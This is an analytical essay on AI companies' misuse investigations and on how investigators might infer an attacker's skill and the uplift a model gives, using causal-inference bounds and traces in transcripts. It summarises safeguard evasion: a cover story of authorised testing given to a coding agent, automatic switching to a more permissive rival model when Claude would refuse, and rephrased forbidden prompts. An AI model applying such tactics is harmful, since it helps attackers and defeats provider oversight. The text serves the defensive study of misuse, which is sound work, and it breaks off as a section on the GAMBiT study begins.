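# Judging Attacker Skill and AI Uplift from AI Companies' Misuse Investigations

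## What do AI companies see when they investigate misuse?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), employ investigators who look for people using the models for hacking, fraud, covert propaganda, surveillance or weapons work. The investigators read the records of suspect accounts, try to identify who runs them, close the accounts, and publish some of their findings. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how criminals and governments use AI.

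Some published reports also judge attackers' ability. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), for example, describes people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the company's view, such work used to take years of training. Such a judgement concerns what the same person would have managed without the model, which no log contains.

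AI companies began publishing these reports only recently. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published early accounts at the same time, describing state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Google's threat intelligence group published a report on misuse of its Gemini models in January 2025, and Anthropic published its first report in March 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking and biology. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two propaganda efforts that used invented journalists and a think tank as fronts.

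### From first signal to ban

Many investigations begin with a classifier, a program that scores prompts and answers for signs of prohibited use and can block them immediately. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, so the model gave no help. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways related to how well it spreads and evades immune defences. Staff looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The inquiry led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service.

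In other cases, staff find the account through their own searches, or someone outside the company reports it. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip that led to a Kenyan account producing fake grassroots posts. The starting point affects how much investigators know. A classifier alert gives them a piece of text and an account, while All Eyes on Wagner could independently confirm who the people in the network were.

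The usage log is the provider's record of what the account did. (A provider is a company that runs a model for users and can see some or all of their activity on it.) For a chat account, the log holds prompts, answers and uploaded files. Coding agents, which are models that take actions with software tools over many steps, leave a fuller record. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs commands on the user's machine, so its log can include the commands, the resulting error messages, and each correction and retry. This iteration trace is the closest a provider comes to watching somebody work. When a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, Anthropic could also examine the standing instructions the criminal had written for the agent in a file, which combined a cover story about authorised security testing with a set of preferred attack methods.

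The log also holds connection data, which sometimes contradicts what a user claims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked from mainland China, because they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters commonly used there and were mostly active during business hours there.

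Investigators then have to decide which accounts belong together. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so any single account would have shown only a fraction of his work. One account can also have many users. An account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had produced the whole application in about an hour. Anyone who judged that customer's expertise from the account's full history would have mixed in other customers' work. Stolen access keys cause a similar problem because the thief's activity appears under the key owner's name.

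Investigators turn to public sources and other companies to learn what happened outside their platform. Anthropic matched text that Claude had written for a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova to a published Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views, but could not determine what share of the outlet's output came from the model. Microsoft separately described a method of attacking hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi that Anthropic had seen in the logs of a suspected Russian espionage group. Outside evidence can greatly change investigators' understanding of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began as an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts and ended up covering a website of copied academic work and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI reported the AI activity and the non-AI activity under separate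 headings.

At the end of an investigation, the provider bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers, and passes technical indicators such as web addresses to other companies and sometimes to governments. A ban may achieve little. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. A consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service lost his account, but the finished system ran on local machines with a local model. Finally, the provider publishes a small selection of its cases. Anthropic describes those it publishes as the most notable and novel and warns that they are not typical, which raises the separate problem of unpublished cases.

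### What stays outside the record

A provider sees only the part of a project that involves its own models. Some of the rest happens before the first prompt. The Kenyan operator chose the political message and drafted topics and posts, then had Claude turn them into batches of fifty tweets. In the Central African case, the user arrived with templates and standing instructions, so Anthropic inferred that most of the planning had happened offline. Readers who treat such logs as a record of the whole project will overestimate the model's contribution.

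Companies can also miss work done in the middle of a project. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic says it has only a limited view of the overall programme. It knows of a test firing, and believes the test failed, because the group came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. If the group had solved the problem without Claude, that work would have been missing from Anthropic's logs.

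Users fill some of these gaps with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people it bans increasingly appear to use several models. The developer of the virologists' platform automated the switch with code that sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model whenever Claude was likely to refuse. When a user goes silent after an unanswered request, a company may not know whether they gave up, worked out the answer alone, or asked another company's model.

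Investigators also usually lack the operator's history, which is probably the most serious gap when judging skill. They learn about a person's training when the person mentions it or public sources describe it. OpenAI reports that some workers in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese espionage group as undergraduates in computing, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Biographical evidence is rarely this good, and more often investigators have either an unverified boast, such as a Russian drone team's claim of funding from the Ministry of Defence, or no information at all.

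Investigators find it equally hard to see what happens after the output leaves the platform. For the Cambodian scam, OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed. Their figures suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either. Investigators also cannot infer the effect from the quality of the output. In one propaganda case in the same report, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

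AI providers offer approved business customers zero-data-retention agreements, under which they do not store prompts or answers. Anthropic makes exceptions where the law requires storage or where it needs the data to combat misuse, and it always keeps the classifiers' results. An investigator may therefore have a flag but not the conversation that triggered it. The virologists' platform sent its users' traffic through a zero-data-retention service, but its developers built the software with Claude through accounts outside that service and discussed their customers openly in them.

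Anthropic has since narrowed the gap for its strongest systems. From 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stores all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of customers with zero-retention agreements. It says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt to get one through. A long run of attempts also reveals more about the writer's skill than a single prompt does. But unless the system flags the material or the law requires the company to keep it, the early weeks of a three-month campaign will be gone by the time anyone looks. For ordinary consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and classifier scores for seven, according to its undated policy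 page *Data input controls and audit*.

### Three claims about one transcript

Suppose two people each want a script that renames two thousand holiday photos by date. Ana, a professional programmer, could write it in half an hour, while Ben, who has never written code, couldn't write it in a week. Both type the same sentence into a chatbot, and two minutes later both have a working script.

Ana's and Ben's transcripts are identical, and their results are equally sophisticated, meaning they look equally advanced regardless of who or what produced them. But Ana and Ben differ greatly in skill, which is what a person can do without the AI help in question, given stated time and resources. Both relied on the model, meaning they used it for the task, but only Ben depended on it, because he could not have done the job without it or some substitute. Uplift is the difference between what a person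 achieves with the model and what the same person would have achieved under a stated alternative, called the baseline. If the baseline is no AI, the uplift is 28 minutes saved for Ana and the entire script for Ben.

Ben's gain can disappear with a different baseline. If he would otherwise have asked another chatbot, he would have had his renamed photographs anyway, so he needed help but not from this particular model. Ana's gain can grow with a different baseline. She can write the script herself, but without the model she might never have found the half hour to do it, and the photographs would have kept their old names.

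Three claims need separate evidence: that an actor used AI, that the actor depended on it, and that the actor would have failed without it. A log is usually enough to establish use. Establishing dependence requires knowing how skilled the actor was, which a log shows at best indirectly. Establishing that the actor would have failed without AI also requires knowing what alternatives the actor had and whether the actor would have taken them.

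Published reports do not always make these distinctions, partly because "uplift" is such a broad term. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. By that definition, an expert who works twice as fast with AI and a beginner who could not have started without it have both received uplift. Anthropic also bases its estimates partly on what it knows about its models. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, based on the content of the exchanges and the inability of the two older models involved to do expert-level biology. This is a reasonable way to set an upper limit on the help a model gave, but it does not show how much of that help the researcher needed.

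Security analysts had scales for attacker skill long before chatbots. One widely used scale is part of STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for sharing information about attacks. OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, announced the current version, 2.1, in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). The corrected edition grades attackers on seven levels (OASIS, 2025). The scale is called "sophistication", but OASIS defines it as the attacker's skill level.

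| Level | What the attacker can do |
| --- | --- |
| None | Runs tools without understanding them; cannot launch a targeted attack |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses; relies on others for tools and strategy |
| Intermediate | Handles existing attack toolkits proficiently, makes small changes to them, plans the attack |
| Advanced | Builds tools against publicly known weaknesses; relies on others to find the weaknesses |
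| Expert | Attacks unknown weaknesses as well; builds tools from scratch |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded professional team that discovers weaknesses and invents techniques |
| Strategic | Acts for a state and can plant weaknesses in products or supply chains |

The levels are based on both what attackers produce and what they understand. Before AI models could write code, the two mostly went together, because someone who built a custom tool generally knew how it worked. An operator who has a model build the tool meets the "advanced" criterion for output but may meet only the "none" criterion for understanding. The lower levels also depend on whether attackers "rely on others" for their tools, and OASIS leaves unclear whether a model counts as one of those others. Anthropic has similarly concluded from its own cases that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind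 an operation.

Money and staff complicate the scale further. OASIS is meant to grade skill separately from resources, because an attacker's budget may not match their skill, but its top two levels describe funded teams and state actors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, splits the profile into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This split is useful for reading case reports because a model may make up for a lack of one attribute without helping with the others. For example, a lone operator who handles dozens of victims at once with a model's help may have been highly skilled but lacked staff.

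Two published findings show how widely claims about attackers' reliance on AI can differ. Anthropic wrote that North Korean workers who hold remote programming jobs under false identities "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks" without AI. This hedged claim of dependence doesn't establish that the workers would have lost their jobs without Claude, since a rival model might have kept them employed. OpenAI came closer to observing what happens when a user has to do without its model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Those reports also described the use of locally run Chinese models in such operations, so the episode provides evidence about doing without OpenAI's model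 but little about doing without AI.

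## What does it mean to say that a model took someone beyond their own skill?

Suppose Carl, who has no known history of hacking, opens an account with an AI company and within 30 days breaks into a retailer's server using code that the company's model wrote. To conclude that Carl went beyond his own skill, an investigator has to compare that month with a baseline, an imagined month in which Carl lacked the model. Statisticians call the results of the two months potential outcomes. Let Y1 be the result with the model and Y0 the result under the baseline, each scored 1 if Carl gets in within 30 days and 0 if he doesn't. The investigator is claiming that Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0.

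Only Y1 happened. Having Carl try again without the model would not reveal Y0, because he may have learned a good deal from the first break-in. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. This difficulty is usually called the fundamental problem of statistical causality, as in *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017), a paper about statistical evidence in court. Any statement about Y0 is therefore an inference from what Carl is like or from how other people have fared.

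Y0 is also ambiguous about effort, because without the model Carl might have tried and failed, or never tried. Both give Y0 = 0, but only a failed attempt is evidence about his skill, so a claim about skill requires Y0 to be the result of a serious attempt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates attempts from success by estimating how many people attempt an attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. A model that leads competent people to attempt fraud raises the number of attackers without taking anyone beyond their own skill.

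### Compared with what?

Dawid and his co-authors use the example of Ann, who took two aspirins and lost her headache. Otherwise, she might have taken nothing, or three aspirins, or paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The meaning of "the aspirin cured her" is unclear until somebody picks one of these alternatives for comparison. Carl's case has the same problem, with at least seven alternatives.

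| Baseline | What Carl would have had | What the comparison helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Everything attackers used before language models | How far AI as a whole has changed crime |
| Web search only | Search engines, manuals and forums | Whether the model added to public information |
| Another provider's model | A rival chatbot with its own rules on refusal | Whether one company could have stopped him |
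| Open-weight model | A model he can download and run himself | Whether any company could have stopped him by closing his account |
| Bought tools | A ready-made attack kit | Whether AI replaced something already on sale |
| Hired help | A paid hacker | Whether the model saved money or supplied a skill he couldn't buy |
| More time | Several months without AI instead of 30 days | Whether he lacked the ability or only the speed |

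As with Ben and his holiday photographs, the answer may change from row to row, and the right row depends on the decision being made. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) argues that choosing the comparison can be as much a matter of policy as of science. Its example is governments suing tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. Smokers tend to die younger, so the companies could argue that smoking had saved health services money. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence. They compare the real world with an imagined one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health.

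When the baseline for measuring uplift includes other AI models, a model can show no uplift even though the attacker needed AI to succeed. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and Carl would have switched to the second if the first had refused. Neither model was necessary, so each company can truthfully report no uplift over its rival, even if Carl would have failed with neither model. Lawyers ask whether an outcome would have occurred "but for" the alleged cause, and Dawid and Musio (2021) warn in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that this test cannot handle many cases with several competing causes. Readers of a "no uplift" finding therefore need to know whether the baseline included other models.

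Measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what a model adds to conventional tools such as search engines, public documents and ordinary software, but search engines now have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that Anthropic has described a comparison group as having "2023 level online resources", and that researchers may struggle to recreate such conditions on today's internet. With a 2023 baseline, uplift includes everything AI has added since. If the baseline is instead whatever is available today, uplift is only what one more model adds, and it can shrink as rival models improve, even while attacks become easier.

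Finally, the investigator has to decide when the two versions of Carl's life divide. If they divide on the day he opened his account, the other Carl never learned anything from the model. If they divide on the day of the break-in, the other Carl has already learned from the model for a month and may well succeed without its help that day. Dawid and Musio raise the same problem for a patient who took a drug for three years. They ask whether she fell ill because she took it at all, or because she took it for three years instead of two.

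### New abilities and faster work

Scoring Carl's month as 0 or 1 discards a lot of information. A model may also help him work faster, attack more victims or do more difficult things, which Anthropic calls speed, scale and depth. Murray and colleagues similarly distinguish greater capability, greater throughput and attacks that were previously impossible, a division from earlier research on cyberattacks.

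Whether a model that only speeds someone up has taken them beyond their own skill depends largely on whether a delay counts as a failure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) reports that courts also count something as a cause if the outcome would have happened later without it. By that test, the model caused Ana's holiday-photo script, because she would have finished it 28 minutes later on her own. *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) avoids the issue by considering only whether the outcome occurs within a set period. The choice of period can then decide the answer. If the retailer is going to repair its server in a week and Carl would need three weeks alone, he gets in only because the model speeds him up. Anthropic describes attackers in a similar race to exploit newly published flaws. If nobody is ever going to repair the server, the same gain in speed only saves Carl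 two weeks.

Judging whether a model increased the scale of an attack requires counting the victims or targets and realistically estimating how the attacker would have done the work without the model. One criminal in Anthropic's cases downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning program, to search them for passwords and keys left in the code. Although no human could read that much code, the fair comparison is with what the same criminal could have automated without a model, which might have been nearly as much.

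"Depth" comes closest to describing work beyond a person's own skill, though Anthropic uses the word loosely, to mean both specialist knowledge and how far attackers get into a system. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, people with the model, and the model alone to separate the person's contribution from the model's. If the model alone does as well as Carl with the model, Carl probably contributed little beyond choosing the target.

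Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a single measure, U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If performance means scripts per hour, U is 15 for Ana, whose time per script fell from 30 minutes to two. For Ben, who could not have written the script without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny.

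The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the starting level. A rise from one success in a million attempts to five gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%. The denominator may also be zero because the deadline was short or the sample was small. If all 20 people in a comparison group fail, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about one in seven.

### From a group to one person

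In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. According to Dawid and Musio, the court found that the women had not established the first claim for daily doses of up to 40 milligrams, although it could consider the claim for 80. The second claim failed in both test cases.

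Dawid and Musio call the general question one about the effects of causes and the individual question one about the causes of effects. "If a thousand beginners get this model, how many more of them will break into a server?" is about effects. Researchers can answer it by giving the model to a random half of a group and comparing success rates, without knowing Y0 for anyone who had the model. "Did the model make the difference for Carl?" is about causes. Carl used the model and got in, and the only uncertainty is whether he got in because of it.

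Pearl calls the chance that the connection holds the probability of necessity. Here, it is the chance that Carl, who had the model and succeeded, would have failed without it. Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who failed without the model would have succeeded with it. The two can differ greatly. Someone who fires at a person from a kilometre away will almost certainly miss, so the shot's probability of sufficiency is low. If the shot does hit and kills the person, its probability of necessity is high, because the victim would have lived without it. Similarly, a model that rarely gets beginners into a server may still have been necessary for the one beginner who got in.

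Whether the model was necessary depends on whether Carl could have achieved the same result another way. A transcript in which the model does all the work is good evidence that the model could do the job, but weak evidence of what Carl would have done without it.

A model can also be one of several things an attacker needed. Carl may have needed a stolen password as well. The probabilities for different causes of one event can add up to more than 1 (Dawid et al.), so if there is a 60% chance that Carl needed the model, the chance that he needed the password can still be higher than 40%.

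### What success rates can establish

Group results do place limits on the individual answer. Imagine a large trial of people like Carl, with and without the model. Let p1 be the success rate with the model and p0 the success rate under the baseline. Everyone in the population belongs to one of four types:

- a share *a* would succeed only with the model;
- a share *b* would succeed either way;
- a share *c* would succeed only without the model, because it would lead them astray;
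- the rest would fail either way.

It follows that p1 = a + b and p0 = b + c. Carl succeeded with the model, so he belongs to the first or second type, and the probability that he needed it is a/(a + b), or a/p1. The trial gives p1 and p0 but not *a*. However, *b* cannot be larger than p0, so *a* must be at least p1 − p0. Nor can *a* be larger than p1, or larger than 1 − p0, since everyone of the first type fails without the model. Dividing by p1 gives the bounds:

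max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, showed that these bounds are the tightest possible without further data or assumptions.

Suppose that 30% succeed with the model and 12% without AI. (Dawid and his co-authors use the same percentages for an imaginary aspirin trial.) Two very different populations of 100 people fit these rates:

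| Type of person | Model least often necessary | Model most often necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds only with the model | 18 | 30 |
| Succeeds either way | 12 | 0 |
| Succeeds only without the model | 0 | 12 |
| Fails either way | 70 | 58 |
| Probability of necessity | 18/30 = 0.60 | 30/30 = 1 |

So the chance that Carl needed the model is at least 0.60 and may be as high as 1. If the baseline is instead another company's model, with which 25% succeed, the lower bound falls to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, while the upper bound stays at 1. Carl and his transcript are the same in both cases, and only what he would otherwise have used is different.

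Courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the risk, because the lower bound passes one half when p1 is more than twice p0. A smaller increase does not show that the probability is below one half. If 30% succeed with the model and 25% without, the model raises success by only a fifth, but the probability that Carl needed it could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, as they might for an easy task. If 90% succeed with the model and 40% without, the probability is between 0.56 and 0.67.

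These figures don't account for uncertainty in the success rates. If the rates of 30% and 12% each came from a group of 100 people, sampling error alone would give the lower bound of 0.60 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.78.

The lower bound is exact if the model never turns a success into a failure, so that *c* is zero. This assumption is called monotonicity. A trial can refute it, if people do worse with the model, but cannot confirm it, because nobody can observe how the same person does both with and without the model. It is doubtful for language models, which sometimes write faulty code or suggest approaches that don't work. The word "uplift" makes the problem easy to overlook because it implies an improvement, whereas a measured effect can also be zero or negative, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. If *c*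 is above zero, the true probability is higher than the lower bound. For given success rates, the more people the model causes to fail, the more likely it is that those who succeeded with it needed it.

All of this assumes that the groups are comparable, which random assignment achieves within a trial, and that Carl is comparable with the people in the trial. People who choose to ask a chatbot for help with a break-in may differ from volunteers whom researchers assign to use one. Tian and Pearl show why this matters with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of those 2,000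 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1.

Knowing more about the individual can narrow the range considerably. In another invented example from Dawid et al., a treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the lower bound is 0.5. Half of the patients have a trait that changes how they respond. Recovery rises from 12% to 60% among these patients, which gives a lower bound of 0.8, and falls from 24% to 12% among the rest, which gives a lower bound of zero. Prior skill could easily be such a trait in Carl's case, and an investigator who learned that he had worked as a network engineer would have to use the success rates of network engineers.

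*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2022) examines an ideal case in which a cause works entirely through a chain of intermediate events and researchers know the probabilities at every link. Even then, evidence that the intermediate events took place only modestly raises confidence that the cause produced the outcome. A log of Carl's break-in is largely a record of intermediate events, so it is more likely to settle whether the model took Carl beyond his own skill if it also shows what he already knew.

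## Which traces in a transcript show the operator's skill, and how reliably?

People rarely tell a chatbot what they already know, so investigators have to infer it from how people ask, what they notice and how they react when something breaks. Ana the programmer and Ben the beginner produced identical transcripts because their photo-renaming script worked the first time. Suppose instead that the script gives hundreds of photos the wrong date. Ana writes that it is using the day she copied the files to her computer and should use the date the camera stored. Ben writes, "The dates are wrong, please fix." The model repairs the script for both of them, but their messages suggest that only Ana could have managed alone.

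Neither message proves it. Ana could easily have written Ben's message if she had been late for dinner.

### How far one trace moves the odds

The value of Ben's message as evidence depends on how often dependent and competent operators send one like it, where "competent" means not dependent on the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of dependent operators and 40% of competent operators report errors without offering a diagnosis. The likelihood ratio is then 80/40, or 2. The investigator multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so even odds become 2:1 that the operator is dependent, a probability of about 67%.

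A diagnosis from the operator can be stronger evidence than the lack of one. Only 20% of dependent operators offer a diagnosis, compared with 60% of competent ones, so seeing one moves even odds to 3:1 in favour of competence.

Two more signals, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the odds of dependence from 2:1 to 8:1, but only if the signals are independent, meaning that within each group, people who show one signal are no more likely than others to show the next. This is often false. A programmer in a hurry writes short requests, pastes in error messages without comment and asks for the whole job at once, so an investigator may mistake three effects of haste for three separate signs of incompetence. If the same hurried 40% of competent operators show all three signals, the combination is as common among competent operators as any one signal alone. At most 80% of dependent operators show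 all three, so the odds cannot rise above 2:1.

The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten operators in similar cases is dependent, the odds start at 1:9, and even a true ratio of 8 raises the probability of dependence to just 47%. Real figures for the starting odds and the ratio are hard to get, because researchers have to collect transcripts from people whose skill they have tested separately.

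Political scientists who study single events, such as the outbreak of a war, sort evidence by similar logic in a method called process tracing. One kind of evidence is a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible. If Ben depended on the model, his log should contain no point at which he did the part he supposedly couldn't do. Perhaps 98% of dependent operators' logs pass this test, but so do 60% of competent operators' logs, since many competent people never show their skill in the log. Passing multiplies the odds of dependence by only 1.6, while failing divides them by 20.

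Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a hypothesis, but failing one is only weak evidence against it. For example, Ben might ask where to paste the script. If 10% of dependent operators and 0.5% of competent ones ever ask this, asking multiplies the odds that Ben is dependent by 20, but not asking hardly changes them.

Signs of competence are usually better evidence of an operator's skill than signs of incompetence. An expert can look ignorant without trying, but a beginner who looks expert must have got the knowledge from somewhere, possibly a website or another chatbot.

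### Eight traces and their rival explanations

| Trace | Usual reading | Rival reading | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague requests | Does not know what the job involves | Haste, or weak English | Do the requests become precise when the model gets something wrong? |
| Elementary questions | Lacks the basics | Knows the field but not this tool | Do the questions concern the whole field or one product? |
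| Error messages pasted without comment | Cannot diagnose faults | Pasting is quicker than explaining | What does the operator do once the model's fixes have failed? |
| Wrong answers accepted | Cannot judge the output | Never used the answer, or repaired it elsewhere | Does the mistake survive in the operator's later files? |
| Own code, notes or data | Had the skill beforehand | Copied or bought the material | Can the operator explain or change it? |
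| Requests for whole jobs | Cannot do the parts | Delegates to save time | Does the operator set requirements that only an informed person would think of? |
| Same request repeated after failure | Has no other ideas | Retrying is cheap and sometimes works | Do the retries change anything relevant? |
| More advanced requests over time | Learned from the model | Someone else took over the account | Does the operator apply an earlier lesson to a new task unprompted? |

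People can easily copy precise wording without understanding it. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers how much chatbot users know about computing and security. In its illustration, a user who asks how to decrypt ".locky" files after a ransomware attack gets five points out of five, and one who complains that their PC wants money to free their locked files gets two. But victims can read the ending ".locky" off their own screens. Conversely, people writing in a second language may use clumsy words to describe a problem they fully understand. Ana's message about the dates would be just as revealing in broken English, because she names a cause in it.

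Questions also give evidence of what a user knows. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes instructions for having a model list what chatbot users know and don't know, partly from what their questions take for granted. In one example, a user asks whether Americans receive more doses of Comirnaty than of Spikevax. The user doesn't know the figures but knows the brand names of two vaccines. Similarly, if Ana asks whether the script can handle photos with no stored date, she is asking for help, but a beginner probably wouldn't know that such photos exist.

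The same instructions treat correcting the chatbot as a possible sign of greater knowledge, as when a user points out that a recommended clothing brand closed years ago. But a user can notice a bad result without being able to explain it. Ben doesn't need to know anything about code to see that a picture of last summer's beach carries a January date. His complaint shows that he checked the output, while Ana's shows that she understands how the script works.

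An operator's failure to notice a model's mistake is harder to interpret. The investigator needs enough expertise to know that the answer was wrong, and then has to find out whether the operator used it. If the next file the operator uploads no longer contains the mistake, and the model did not remove it, someone or something outside the log did.

Material that operators bring can be strong evidence of earlier skill, if they made it themselves. If Ben uploads an elegant script and then asks which line holds the name of the folder, he probably didn't write it. Delegating a whole job is weak evidence either way, because senior programmers often hand whole jobs to junior colleagues. The instructions are more informative. For example, Ana might ask for the entire script but insist that it print the new file names for her approval before it changes any files.

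Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so resending a failed request is often a sensible first step. After several failures, a competent operator is more likely to narrow the problem down, for instance by running the script on a single photo. Investigators also need to know whether the operator came up with this change of approach, since the model may have suggested it earlier.

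If Ben's requests grow more advanced over a month, he may have learned to program, or he may only have learned what to ask for. Even if he really is skilled by the fourth week, that is little evidence of what he could do in the first.

### Guessing expertise from conversations

Several research groups have used language models to judge users' expertise from what they type. The largest of these studies, Microsoft's *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4 Turbo to grade each user's expertise in the topic on a five-point scale in 25,033 English conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from June 2024. The model labelled 63.9% of users novices and 1.6% experts.

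To check the model's labels, three of the researchers each graded 50 conversations. They found five levels too hard to tell apart, so they used three, and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. This shows that people and the model grade the conversations in roughly the same way, but both could be wrong about the users' skill, because nobody tested the users. The grading instructions also describe novices as people who may ask vague or general questions, so an expert who types lazily is likely to be labeled a novice.

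Palta and colleagues also had the model guess users' expertise from the chatbot's replies alone. In 57.4% of conversations, this guess was higher than the one based on the user's own words. Anyone who reads a whole transcript may therefore overestimate the user's expertise, because fluent, technical replies can make the user seem more knowledgeable.

A grader can also rate the same text differently each time. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o single questions from two academic test collections and asked it five times how expert the person asking was. They measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With a plain prompt, kappa was 0.41 for one collection and 0.31 for the other. For the second collection, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 83% of the time. That may have been the best answer available because,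 as Cao and Huang point out, anyone can copy a question full of jargon from the web.

To address this, they built a system to ask users short questions about what they know and how they reason, using strategies learned through practice on simulated users. With an average of 1.2 rounds of questions, it was nearly three times as accurate as existing methods. An investigator reading the log of a closed account can't question the operator. But a model's output during ordinary work often includes clarifying questions, and the operator's reply to an unexpected technical question is better evidence of skill than a prepared opening prompt.

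David and colleagues report better figures for *ProfiLLM*, whose average error fell by 55–65% after a single prompt, but the users were synthetic. The researchers derived three typical profiles from 63 people's questionnaires about their own abilities, generated 352 artificial users from those profiles, and told them to write at their assigned level. Another model then graded the conversations, and the researchers discarded those in which the user's behaviour did not fit the profile well enough. This removed experts who write in a hurry and beginners who have rehearsed well, the users who make the task difficult in practice.

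*KnowSim* (2026) comes closer to measuring this directly, because it grouped human participants by their scores on a test they took before talking to the chatbot. In a mathematics task, conversations in one arm of the study averaged 13.1 turns for the least knowledgeable group and 6.4 for the most knowledgeable. In a second task, with questions from specialist fields, ratings of the conversations varied much less with the user's knowledge. So a trace that separates beginners from experts in one kind of work may barely do so in another.

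Conversation length is an ambiguous sign of skill, even when the subject stays the same. A long conversation may come from a struggling beginner or an absorbed specialist. In the Copilot data, users labelled as more expert wrote more words.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the classification of conversations as a measuring instrument, validate it against human judgement before using it, and carry its uncertainty into their later estimates. Validation against human judgement is too lenient for judging an operator's skill, because human readers can make the same mistakes as the model. The classification has to be compared with what the operator can do when tested.

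### Attackers whose skill researchers had tested

For hacking, the best data of this kind come from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its ReSCIND programme studies how defenders might exploit attackers' psychological weaknesses. In the programme's GAMBiT project, 61 people each spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated company network and steal valuable data. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*.

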